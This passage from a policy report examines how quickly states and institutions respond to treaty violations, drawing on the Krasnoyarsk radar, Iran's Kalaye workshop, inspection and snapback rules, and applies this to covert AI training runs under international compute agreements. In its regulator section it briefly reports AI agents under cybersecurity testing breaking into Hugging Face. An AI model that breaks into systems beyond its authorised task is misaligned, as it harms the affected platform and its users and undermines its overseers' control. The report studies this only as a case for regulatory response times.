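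The threat was more credible when it concerned START, the treaty on long-range weapons that the two sides were still negotiating. In August 1988 the United States declared that it could not conclude START while the radar stood. Arms Control Wonk (2019) argues that Gorbachev wanted and needed that treaty. The radar also put the ABM Treaty at risk, because Pentagon officials wanted to declare a "material breach", which would have entitled the United States to end the treaty. Moscow wanted to keep it. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that Shevardnadze gave both reasons in his speech, saying that dismantling the station would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to START.

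These reasons explain the decision better than the change of leader alone, since Gorbachev had held power for four and a half years before he gave way. Still, a less reform-minded leader might have held out. Gorbachev was trying to cut military spending, and his policy of openness made it harder to defend a violation that his own officials recognized.

### How the accused gains time

Denial is easy for the accused because the accuser has to rebut each new explanation. After 1985, Soviet leaders apparently stopped telling their American counterparts in private that the Krasnoyarsk radar tracked satellites, but Moscow did not publicly admit the radar's real purpose until 1989. The accused can also demand evidence, which the accuser may be unable to provide without exposing intelligence sources. Russia used both denials and demands for evidence in the dispute over its 9M729 missile.

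A violator can respond with an accusation of its own, which gives the accuser something to defend. The Soviet Union said the American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain were illegal because they stood outside American territory. The United States answered that it was modernizing old radars that the treaty had exempted. Shevardnadze repeated the charge even while admitting the Soviet violation, so he may have believed it, but it also gave the Soviets something to trade. At the 1988 review the Soviet delegation raised another radar, at Vardø in Norway, and White House staff had to find out what it was.

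Offers of compromise can have the same effect. Karpov suggested fitting baffles to limit the radar's beam, and later proposed that the two countries run the station together. The Americans considered and rejected both ideas because either would have left in place a building that could later serve a missile defense.

The accused can also grant access in small steps and use the time to remove evidence. Iran did both in 2003 at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. IAEA officials asked about the workshop during a visit on 21 and 22 February, after public reports that Iran might have enriched uranium there. Iran said the workshop had made centrifuge parts but had never used nuclear material. The inspectors asked to see it and to take dust samples, which can contain uranium particles long after work has stopped.

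| Date in 2003 | Event | Weeks since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 21–22 February | Inspectors ask for a visit and samples, and Iran refuses | 0 |
| March | Iran opens part of the site | 1–5 |
| May | Iran opens the whole site but allows no samples | 10–14 |
| 10–13 July | Iran refuses samples again | 20 |
| 9–12 August | Inspectors take samples | 24 |
| 16 September | The IAEA gives Iran the results | 29 |
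| 21 October | Iran admits testing centrifuges with uranium | 34 |
| 10 November | The IAEA reports breaches and concealment | 37 |

Iran argued that it could legally refuse because such visits and samples were compulsory only under the Additional Protocol, an agreement giving inspectors wider powers, which it had not yet signed. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2003) accepted that a workshop making centrifuge parts was not a nuclear facility that Iran had to declare. Iran should have declared the site if it had enriched uranium there, but the inspectors needed samples to show that it had. To get them, they could only appeal to Iran's promise to be transparent.

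In March Iranian officials kept one building closed, saying that it was used for storage and that they had no keys. When the inspectors returned in August, they found "considerable modification of the premises," the IAEA wrote in its next report. Iran said it was turning a storage site into a laboratory. The agency warned that the work could make the samples less accurate and its own checks less reliable.

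Samples from the Kalaye workshop contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match any material Iran had declared. Iran said the particles came from contaminated imported parts. This was possible, so the particles alone did not prove that Iran had enriched uranium there. But the IAEA's experts had also concluded that Iran could not have developed its centrifuges without testing them with uranium gas, and 1.9 kg of imported gas was missing. Iran had said that the gas leaked through faulty valves. In October it admitted using the gas in tests at Kalaye between 1999 and 2002. Early that month it had told inspectors that the workshop's centrifuges had been scrapped, but on 30 and 31 October it showed them the machines. In November the IAEA found that Iran had failed to report the tests or declare the test site, and had repeatedly obstructed inspectors through concealment.

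Getting access took 24 of the 34 weeks between the request and the admission. The laboratories needed only five weeks, less than the two months that Heinonen later assumed for such samples, and the admission came five weeks after the results. Meanwhile, the IAEA's Board had given Iran until the end of October to cooperate fully, and Iran at first threatened to cooperate less. VOA's *Iranian Official Warns of Less Nuclear Cooperation From Tehran* (2003) reported the Iranian ambassador's statement on 22 September that inspectors could no longer take environmental samples or visit non-nuclear sites. The deadline and the laboratory results probably both contributed to the admission, but the dates do not show which mattered more.

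### Warning the violator

Confrontation can be enough to end a violation. The Soviet Union demolished the Krasnoyarsk radar at its own expense, without a war or an American countermeasure specific to the radar. But the violator also learns from an accusation that someone is watching, and often how much they know. It can then stop, hide the activity or hurry to finish it.

Confronting the Soviet Union over its radar at Krasnoyarsk gave it warning but did little harm. It could not move or hide a building some 80 meters high, and satellites could track the construction while diplomats argued. Moscow might have rushed to present the United States with a working radar, but even that would have taken years.

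A workshop is much easier to clear. Iran had dismantled the test equipment at Kalaye by the end of 2002, a few months after the press reported on its larger enrichment plant at Natanz and before inspectors asked about the workshop. It was already moving the work to Natanz, so the publicity may not have been the reason. But Iran rebuilt the workshop in 2003 while it was discussing access with the agency. The inspectors were fortunate that uranium particles are hard to remove completely. They were also investigating past tests, so the delay did not let Iran finish anything at Kalaye that they could have stopped.

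The risk is greater when the activity is still under way and needs only a few more weeks, as training an AI model might. If eight weeks of work remain when the accuser speaks up, and access takes as long as it did at Kalaye, inspectors will arrive 16 weeks after the work has ended. The violator can use those 16 weeks to erase records and move the results elsewhere. Saying nothing would not stop the work either. Confrontation helps then only if the accused agrees to pause at once, or if inspectors can enter within days, as access deadlines in some treaties are meant to ensure.

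The accuser can secure its evidence before it says anything, as the United States, Britain and France did with Fordow, but that uses up time, which is a problem when the activity is brief. It can also ask the accused state to pause the activity and explain it, as Ellis did in 1983. A refusal would be suspicious if an innocent state could pause with almost no disruption. If a pause would idle expensive equipment, an innocent state might also refuse, and the accuser would learn little from the answer.

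## How fast can treaty bodies and the Security Council act?

If the accused state does not give way, the injured state can take the case to an institution. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) notes that no supreme body has the authority to punish states for breaking treaties, so each treaty has its own arrangements. Many large treaties have a governing council of a few dozen member states, which can consider complaints and, under some treaties, approve or stop an inspection. Only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country. Five of its 15 members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent and can veto its resolutions.

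### Procedure, votes and vetoes

Delay at this stage can come from procedure, from gathering votes or from a veto. Procedure alone seldom delays the Security Council. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the day it happened, and imposed a trade embargo four days later. Treaty bodies tend to be slower. Ifft describes them as large and cumbersome, and some can act only if every member agrees.

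Finding the votes can take much longer. A Security Council resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes. The Council imposed sanctions five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, but under the same rules it took 82 days after the fifth, in September 2016. China and the United States spent that time negotiating the text of the new sanctions, which limited North Korea's coal exports, mostly sold to China.

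A veto can make the delay permanent. In May 2022, 13 Council members voted for further sanctions on North Korea, but Russia and China vetoed them. Governments may not even propose a measure if they expect a permanent member to block it. GCSP's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a report by a group of international experts, lists a suspect's allies on the Council among the reasons it is hard even to establish that a state has broken a treaty.

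The IAEA's statute requires its Board of Governors to report a state's noncompliance to the Security Council, but it sets no deadline, and the Council does not have to act on the report. The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025 but did not report it to the Council until 9 September 2026, 15 months later, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

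### What happens if nobody acts

Treaties can limit delay by setting deadlines. The effect of a deadline depends on what happens if it passes without a decision.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives every party the right to request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a place it suspects. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. They must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The inspection goes ahead if the members cannot agree or do not meet.

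The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its point of entry, usually an airport. The convention's verification annex then gives it up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Even with the minimum notice, the state could therefore have up to five days to prepare.

The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) has the opposite default, so preparations for an on-site inspection stop and the request lapses unless at least 30 of the 51 Executive Council members vote for it within 96 hours. The head of the treaty's secretariat has up to six hours to pass the request to the accused state, which then has 72 hours to explain itself, so the Council may have only 18 hours left to consider the answer. If the Council approves the inspection, the team must arrive within six days of the original request.

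If 20 members of a 51-member council want an inspection, 13 oppose it and 18 abstain, the request fails under the test-ban rule because it needs 30 votes, but goes ahead under the chemical weapons rule because stopping it would take 39. States with no strong view can abstain to avoid offending anyone, and their abstentions help whichever side wins by default.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed and reproduced the nuclear deal with Iran, which set a 24-day limit on disputes over inspectors' access. If inspectors asked to visit an undeclared site and Iran objected, the two sides had 14 days from the request to settle the matter. The deal's eight participants then had seven days to advise, by at least five votes, on what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five of the eight votes, enough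 to decide without Iran, Russia or China.

The 24-day limit had gaps. If five participants did not agree, the text gave inspectors no automatic right to enter, and only four of the five Western votes remained after the United States left the deal in 2018. The 24 days also began only when inspectors requested access. Before that, they had to explain their concerns and hear Iran's answer, and the deal set no deadline for that exchange. Still, the limit was a large improvement on 2003, when inspectors waited 24 weeks to take samples at the Kalaye workshop.

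Snapback is a rule under which sanctions return by a fixed date unless the Security Council votes to stop them. Under Resolution 2231, any participant could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue Iran's relief from earlier UN sanctions. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the Council did not adopt one, the earlier sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

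| Procedure | Votes | Deadline | Default if nobody acts | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Three quarters of the Executive Council can stop it | 12 hours after the Council receives the request | The inspection goes ahead | Never |
| Test-ban on-site inspection | 30 of 51 members must approve it | 96 hours after the request | No inspection | Never, as the treaty is not in force |
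| Access dispute under the Iran deal | Five of eight participants can decide what Iran should do | 24 days after the request for access | No automatic access | Apparently never |
| Snapback under the Iran deal | Nine of 15 Council members, with no veto, can keep sanctions relief | 30 days after the notice | Sanctions return | 2025, after a disputed American attempt in 2020 |

The deal also expected participants to try to settle a dispute among themselves before notifying the Council. That process could take 35 days, or longer if they all agreed to extend it. A refusal of access could thus lead to restored sanctions after 24 + 35 + 30 = 89 days, about a quarter of the one-year breakout time the deal was meant to secure.

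### Why the fastest procedure has never been used

No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997, although the United States has accused Russia and several other parties of violating it.

A state may hesitate to request an inspection for several reasons. It must submit the information behind its suspicion, which may expose its sources. The inspectors might find nothing, either because the accuser was wrong or because the accused used its five days to hide the evidence. If the Executive Council decides that the request was abusive, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost. The accused may also request an inspection in return. A party can avoid most of these risks by asking for clarification instead, which the other state must provide within ten days.

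Governments have avoided the Iran deal's access procedure too. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two places in Iran, and Iran refused until late August. The dispute went to the agency's Board, and nobody appears to have started the deal's 24-day process for settling access disputes.

An unused procedure may still deter violations, since a state planning one has to allow for inspectors arriving within days. But the 12-hour rule has never been tested against a determined state, which could still refuse to admit inspectors if the Executive Council did not stop the inspection. An AI agreement with an equally short deadline would face the same uncertainty until a state used it.

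### Snapback in 2025

Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for more than six years when Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025. Most of Resolution 2231's provisions, including snapback, were due to expire on 18 October, ten years after the deal came into effect, so a notice sent after mid-September would have been too late.

The three governments offered to postpone the sanctions by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on how inspections might resume, but the Europeans did not think this was enough.

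| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | Britain, France and Germany notify the Council | 0 |
| 9 September | Iran and the IAEA agree on steps toward new inspections | 12 |
| 19 September | The Council rejects a resolution to continue sanctions relief, with four votes for and nine against | 22 |
| 26 September | The Council rejects a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension by the same vote | 29 |
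| 27 September, midnight GMT | UN sanctions return | 30 |

The resolution on 19 September fell five votes short, so no veto was needed to block it. The default still decided the outcome, because if the Europeans had needed a new resolution to impose sanctions, they might have found the necessary nine votes, but Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed it.

Once a government triggered snapback, the last step took only 30 days. The three European governments had begun the deal's own dispute process in January 2020 but let it run without a deadline because they hoped to save the deal. The 30 days came at the end of more than six years, most of which the Europeans had chosen to spend on diplomacy.

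### The Russian and Chinese objections

Russia and China argued that the notice was invalid because the Europeans had not completed the deal's dispute process and had failed to keep their own promises of economic relief. Under the deal, a notice should describe the accuser's good-faith efforts to exhaust that process. But the operative paragraph of Resolution 2231 requires only that a participant notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The wording therefore favors the Europeans, though no court has ruled on it.

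A year later, Russia still maintained that the resolution had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Under the resolution, the expiry would not happen if snapback had already restored the old sanctions. Russia's argument therefore works only if the European notice was invalid, so it adds little to the first objection.

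Such objections have succeeded before. In August 2020 the United States tried to start snapback, two years after leaving the deal. It relied on the resolution's text, which still listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and its president declined to act on the notice. After 30 days the United States declared that the sanctions were back, but other governments continued to treat them as lifted. In 2025 the three European states were still participants, and most of the Council accepted their notice.

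### Sanctions without monitors

The European Union restored its own sanctions on Iran within two days of the UN deadline, but UN enforcement hardly began. The old resolutions provided for a sanctions committee and an independent panel of experts to investigate violations. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that the Council went a year without any experts because it had to appoint them by consensus and could not agree.

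In September 2026, the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, over uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the reported vote as 23 to three, with eight abstentions. Iran denied any noncompliance and said that it had shut inspectors out because the United States and Israel had attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025.

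A day after the Board's vote, Russia and China opposed a push to reactivate the sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September the United States proposed extending the expert panel's mandate, which was about to expire. Russia first objected to holding the meeting, but it went ahead. Eleven members voted for the extension, but Russia and China vetoed it.

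Resolution 2231 ensured that a veto could not block the return of sanctions ("snapback"), but it restored the old monitoring arrangements unchanged. Appointing experts still required consensus, and extending their mandate still required a resolution that Russia or China could veto. A better snapback would also restore the monitors by default, with a permanent mandate and a way to fill vacancies.

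Governments can sometimes find a substitute. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of a similar panel, which monitored sanctions on North Korea. Seven months later, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own team to monitor those sanctions. The team can publish evidence, but it does not speak for the UN, and countries that reject the sanctions can ignore it more easily.

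The restored sanctions have not brought Iran back into compliance. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in June 2025, and 15 months later the agency's Board was still demanding that Iran meet its obligations. In this case, the response delay (L) did not end when the sanctions returned.

### If the suspect is the United States or China

Research published in 2022 compared how governments had responded to violations of the biological, chemical and nuclear weapons treaties. Governments followed the steps a treaty prescribed only when the violation was large, and responded to small violations with consultation and cooperation. Permanent members of the Security Council and their allies were in practice immune from punishment.

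South Korea disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. It is hard to say whether the small size of the violation or South Korea's alliance with the United States mattered more. The United States and Russia both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles. The other parties asked them for more detailed reports and imposed no penalty.

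In October 2017, investigators working for the UN and the chemical weapons inspectorate blamed the Syrian government for a nerve gas attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, protected Syria with vetoes that ended the investigation the following month.

The research covers only a few cases, but the Council's voting rules give good reason to expect the same result in others. A permanent member must abstain from some decisions about disputes it is involved in, but not from votes on sanctions, so it can veto sanctions against itself.

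A state accused of a violation can also vote on whether the Security Council investigates it. In October 2022, Russia asked the Council to investigate its claim that the United States was running military biological programs in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted in favor, so the proposal would have failed even without a veto. But the United States could have vetoed even a well-founded request.

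If the United States or China were suspected of breaking an AI agreement, the Security Council could do almost nothing against its will, because each has a veto. A treaty body could do more if its rules resembled those for chemical weapons. It could send inspectors within days because the suspect would have no vote, but the suspect could still refuse to admit them. The 1998 American act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. A refusal would strengthen the suspicion, but the case would usually go next to the Security Council, where the suspect could veto any action.

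In principle, snapback could avoid that veto. The parties would agree on penalties in advance, and these would take effect automatically unless the Council voted to cancel them. An accuser with a permanent seat could then veto the cancellation, even if the accused was also a permanent member. But when Russia and China approved snapback in 2015, the likely target was Iran, and the mechanism would restore sanctions that the Council had previously imposed. The United States and China are under no comparable UN sanctions, and both governments would have to accept, when they signed the agreement, that such penalties might one day apply to them.

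Other states could still restrict trade or leave the agreement on their own. The disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile both ended without a Security Council decision.

### How quickly has a regulator acted on AI?

The European Commission's response to an AI incident is a rough comparison, although it concerns regulation rather than a treaty. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

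By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The Commission had several advantages over a treaty body. The companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, so it did not have to discover them. It needed no permission from a council of states, and no foreign government could veto its decision. Since 2 August it had also been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

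Even so, about five months passed between the break-in and the planned start of an investigation. Some of that time may have gone into legal questions, because some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside EU law. The Commission also had less reason to hurry than a government trying to stop a training run, since the break-in was already over. A forbidden four-month training run that began on the day of the break-in would have finished before the investigation was due to start.

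## How much time would a covert AI training run leave?

The four-month run in that comparison was only an example. How long a real run takes depends mainly on how many chips the violator has:

duration = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization).

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilization is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, usually well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

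Suppose a treaty sets its limit at 10^26 FLOP. The violator's chips have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as Nvidia's H100, and run at 40% utilization. A cluster of 100,000 chips performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster of 16,000 chips needs 181 days.

If another state detects the slower run on day 60, 121 days (about 17 weeks) remain for all five stages and for carrying out the decision. Inspectors needed 24 weeks just to get samples from Iran's Kalaye workshop. The faster run would have ended a month before detection.

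OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, offers a rough check on the formula. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI models, estimates that the run took 95 days and used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so these figures imply a utilization of roughly one third. At that utilization, the two example runs would take 35 and 217 days. Estimates of GPT-4's training compute probably draw on the same leak, which weakens the check.

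### Lower limits and shorter runs

A stricter limit prohibits more models, but a violator can also exceed it sooner. The table gives the shortest illegal run for three possible limits, assuming the same chips and utilization as before.

| Limit (FLOP) | 16,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 18 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 | 181 days | 29 days | 3 days |
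| 10^27 | 5 years | 289 days | 29 days |

Governments would have reasons to lower the limit over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less computing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed falls by about a factor of three per year, with a range from two to six. After two years at that rate, a model that once needed 10^26 FLOP would need about a ninth as much. To keep such models illegal, the parties would have to cut the limit to match, and the 16,000 chips would then reach it in 20 days instead of 181. If the agreement slowed research on algorithms, the limit could fall more slowly.

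A limit of 10^26 FLOP is already strict. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed it. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

The right-hand column of the table is an extreme case. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, starts from 20.2 million chips produced worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, which leaves on the order of a million unaccounted for. One state is unlikely to hold all of these in one place. According to the study, a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but the study does not rule one out.

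That many chips is also a small share of current production. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, were equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be 5% of that.

### How long actual runs have lasted

Epoch's table of run lengths includes six models with more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

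| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |

All six runs lasted about three months, though the largest used about 32 times as much computing as the smallest. For larger runs, developers bought more or faster chips instead of training for longer. At the speed assumed above, Grok 3's run would have needed about 113,000 chips, and it would have passed 10^26 FLOP on day 26.

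Training runs have lengthened over a longer period. Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Much of that growth seems to have come early, between GPT-3, which took 15 days in 2020, and GPT-4, which took 95. If training time had kept growing at the same rate after GPT-4, a run like Grok 3's would have taken about six months. The table has no entry after July 2025, so it leaves out the current generation of models.

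Epoch also estimated that a training run stops making economic sense if it lasts longer than 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer that starts later with better ones can still finish first. A violator might accept a longer run, because it has few hidden chips and cannot easily replace them. But it also has a reason to hurry, because every extra week gives other states another chance to notice.

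### When the clock starts

Before a covert training run can start, the violator must divert chips from their declared owners or buy them secretly, then house, power and cool them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, so other states may notice a site of that size before it starts operating. A cluster of 16,000 would draw about 21 MW and be much less conspicuous, since a 2023 estimate counted about 500 data centers above 10 MW. Computing per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so newer chips can do more computing with the same power.

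Early detection can matter more than fast diplomacy. Suppose a state builds a hidden site in eight months and then trains for 29 days. If another state notices the construction after four months, it has about five months to respond before the run ends. If it notices nothing until training has begun, it has at most 29 days.

Whether the accuser can use those five months depends on the treaty. A training run violates a compute limit only once it passes that limit, so the shortest illegal run becomes a violation only as it ends. The accuser would have a stronger case if the treaty also required states to declare large clusters, because an undeclared cluster would then be a violation whatever its purpose, as Syria's undeclared reactor was. Construction gives no warning if the violator runs the forbidden training inside a declared data center and lies about the work.

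### When it stops

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The violator can copy it within hours and keep the copies anywhere. Inspectors who reach the data center a week later can seal the chips but cannot be sure of recovering every copy. The end of the run is therefore a much firmer deadline for a response than the completion of a radar.

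Developers also save intermediate versions during training. If a run on 100,000 chips aims for 10^27 FLOP, it passes a limit of 10^26 on day 29 and finishes on day 289. If a response shuts it down on day 150, the violator still keeps a model trained with about five times the legal amount of compute. The timing of the response matters little for a run that aims only just above the limit, because stopping it nine tenths of the way through leaves the violator with a model it could have trained openly.

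To get the full benefit of a model, a violator still needs chips after the main training run ends. Developers usually train a model further, for example to make it better at using tools, and they also need chips to run it. A state that wants millions of copies working on weapons or AI research needs a large cluster. A late response can therefore reduce what the violator gains, even though it cannot take the weights back.

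Epoch AI found that final training runs took up a minority of research and development computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A state that hid its experiments as well as its final run would take longer and give other states more to detect. But it could do many of the experiments openly, in runs below the limit, and hide only the final run.

### Plan A and the long covert project

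A government might also hide a research program that lasts for years. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly slow AI development and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will follow it. A supplement estimates how large a secret project could be under such an agreement.

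Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the group expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of AI chips. Most of the chips are in data centers too large to hide, and inspectors can trace most of the others through sales records. Alexander reports that a state with the remaining 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

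The supplement's 80% interval is that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Alexander's 1.5% lies just above this range. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out the plan competently. The median at publication was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for detection. The scenario assumes about 500,000, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

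By the formula above, 500,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in six days. The group still expects the hidden project to need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, because that would take a great deal of research. About half of the 200 million chips would be doing such research openly, 200 times as many as the hidden project would have.

| | One covert run | Plan A's covert project |
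|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips | 16,000–100,000 | About 500,000 |
| Goal | A model above 10^26 FLOP | Superintelligence |
| Time before it pays off | 29–181 days | More than ten years |

Even a response as slow as the one to Russia's 9M729 missile, which took at least 92 months, could stop the ten-year project if detection came within the first 28 months. But a state with 500,000 hidden chips could benefit before reaching superintelligence by training a series of forbidden models, each in a few days or weeks.

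The group's members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and the group lists the subject among those that need more research. It thinks other states would very likely detect a project of the assumed size. Its confidence that no such project would remain by 2040 depends on better lie detectors and on inspection tools that protect secrets, so that confidence is a weaker guide to what inspectors could find in the first year.

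Better algorithms could also make the estimate wrong. A hidden project cannot easily get more chips, but it can use ideas from open research, so Plan A lets monitored computing grow and restricts new algorithms. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement wrote that governments could probably build covert projects with more computing and knowledge than outsiders, and asked how a deal would survive once both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm. A decade is a reasonable estimate only while no such algorithm exists. The AI Futures Project also considers covert projects much more worrying if the agreement begins after AI systems have taken over much of AI research.

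### Why the time can shrink during a pause

Two countries may keep to an agreement for years while the time they would have to respond to cheating shrinks. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models this with a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI systems for 36 months but continue safety research. The follower could secretly resume work and overtake the leader while the leader is still waiting.

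The leader keeps its lead if

min(D + ℓ, R) < catch-up time.

Here D is the detection delay, ℓ is the time the leader needs to restart its own program, and R is the time left in the pause. When R is long, this is the earlier condition D + L < T, where the response is a restart and T is the catch-up time.

The follower is six months behind the leader when the pause starts and needs 12 months to catch up. In Gan's calibration, 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows, and the follower must close the last part mainly through its own research.

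Meanwhile, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, so the pace of research doubles every year. A follower that cheats later starts with the same AI systems as the first country did, but has more chips to improve them.

| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter it |
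|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 |

A fixed standard for detection would therefore become useless. Suppose inspectors promise to detect any breach within a year, and they take ten months to detect one that began in month 12. They have kept their promise, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they detected the breach.

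### The price of deterrence

The last column of the table comes from a game in which each country decides whether to join the agreement and whether to cheat. Gan uses the same illustrative values for both countries: 2.5 for cooperation, 3.2 for a successful secret advance, and 1.0 for an open race. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts AI development and the two are in a race.

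Cheating thus gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. In the arithmetic of deterrence, where p is the chance of an effective response in time, it no longer pays once

(1 − p) × 0.7 ≤ p × 1.5,

which means p of at least 32%. Iklé doubted that restorative measures would deter anyone, and restarting a program is purely restorative. It deters in this model because both sides value the agreement, so losing it is a punishment. Deterrence is not the same as safety, however. At the threshold, a follower that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

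Better monitoring raises p but costs money. If findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing and pays 27m for monitoring, so it will not accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least

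0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. In the main example, the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but only by spending more on monitoring than the agreement is worth to them.

Some changes would make the agreement last longer. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. If the follower also had to match the leader's safety research, cooperation would become safer and more valuable, and the agreement would last until month 25.5 in Gan's illustration.

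### Adding a response delay

Gan's main example sets ℓ to zero, so the leader restarts on the day of the finding. Any delay uses up part of the window, so the catch-up time must be at least 6.89 months plus the delay. The paper reports results for delays of one and two months. The entries marked "about" in the next table were calculated from its figures by linear interpolation between the catch-up times above.

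| Delay ℓ (months) | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month of the agreement | Last month at half the monitoring cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.89 | 18.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 7.89 | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| 2 | 8.89 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 9.89 | About 7 | About 21 |
| 4 | 10.89 | About 4 | About 17 |
| 5 | 11.89 | Less than 1 | About 13 |
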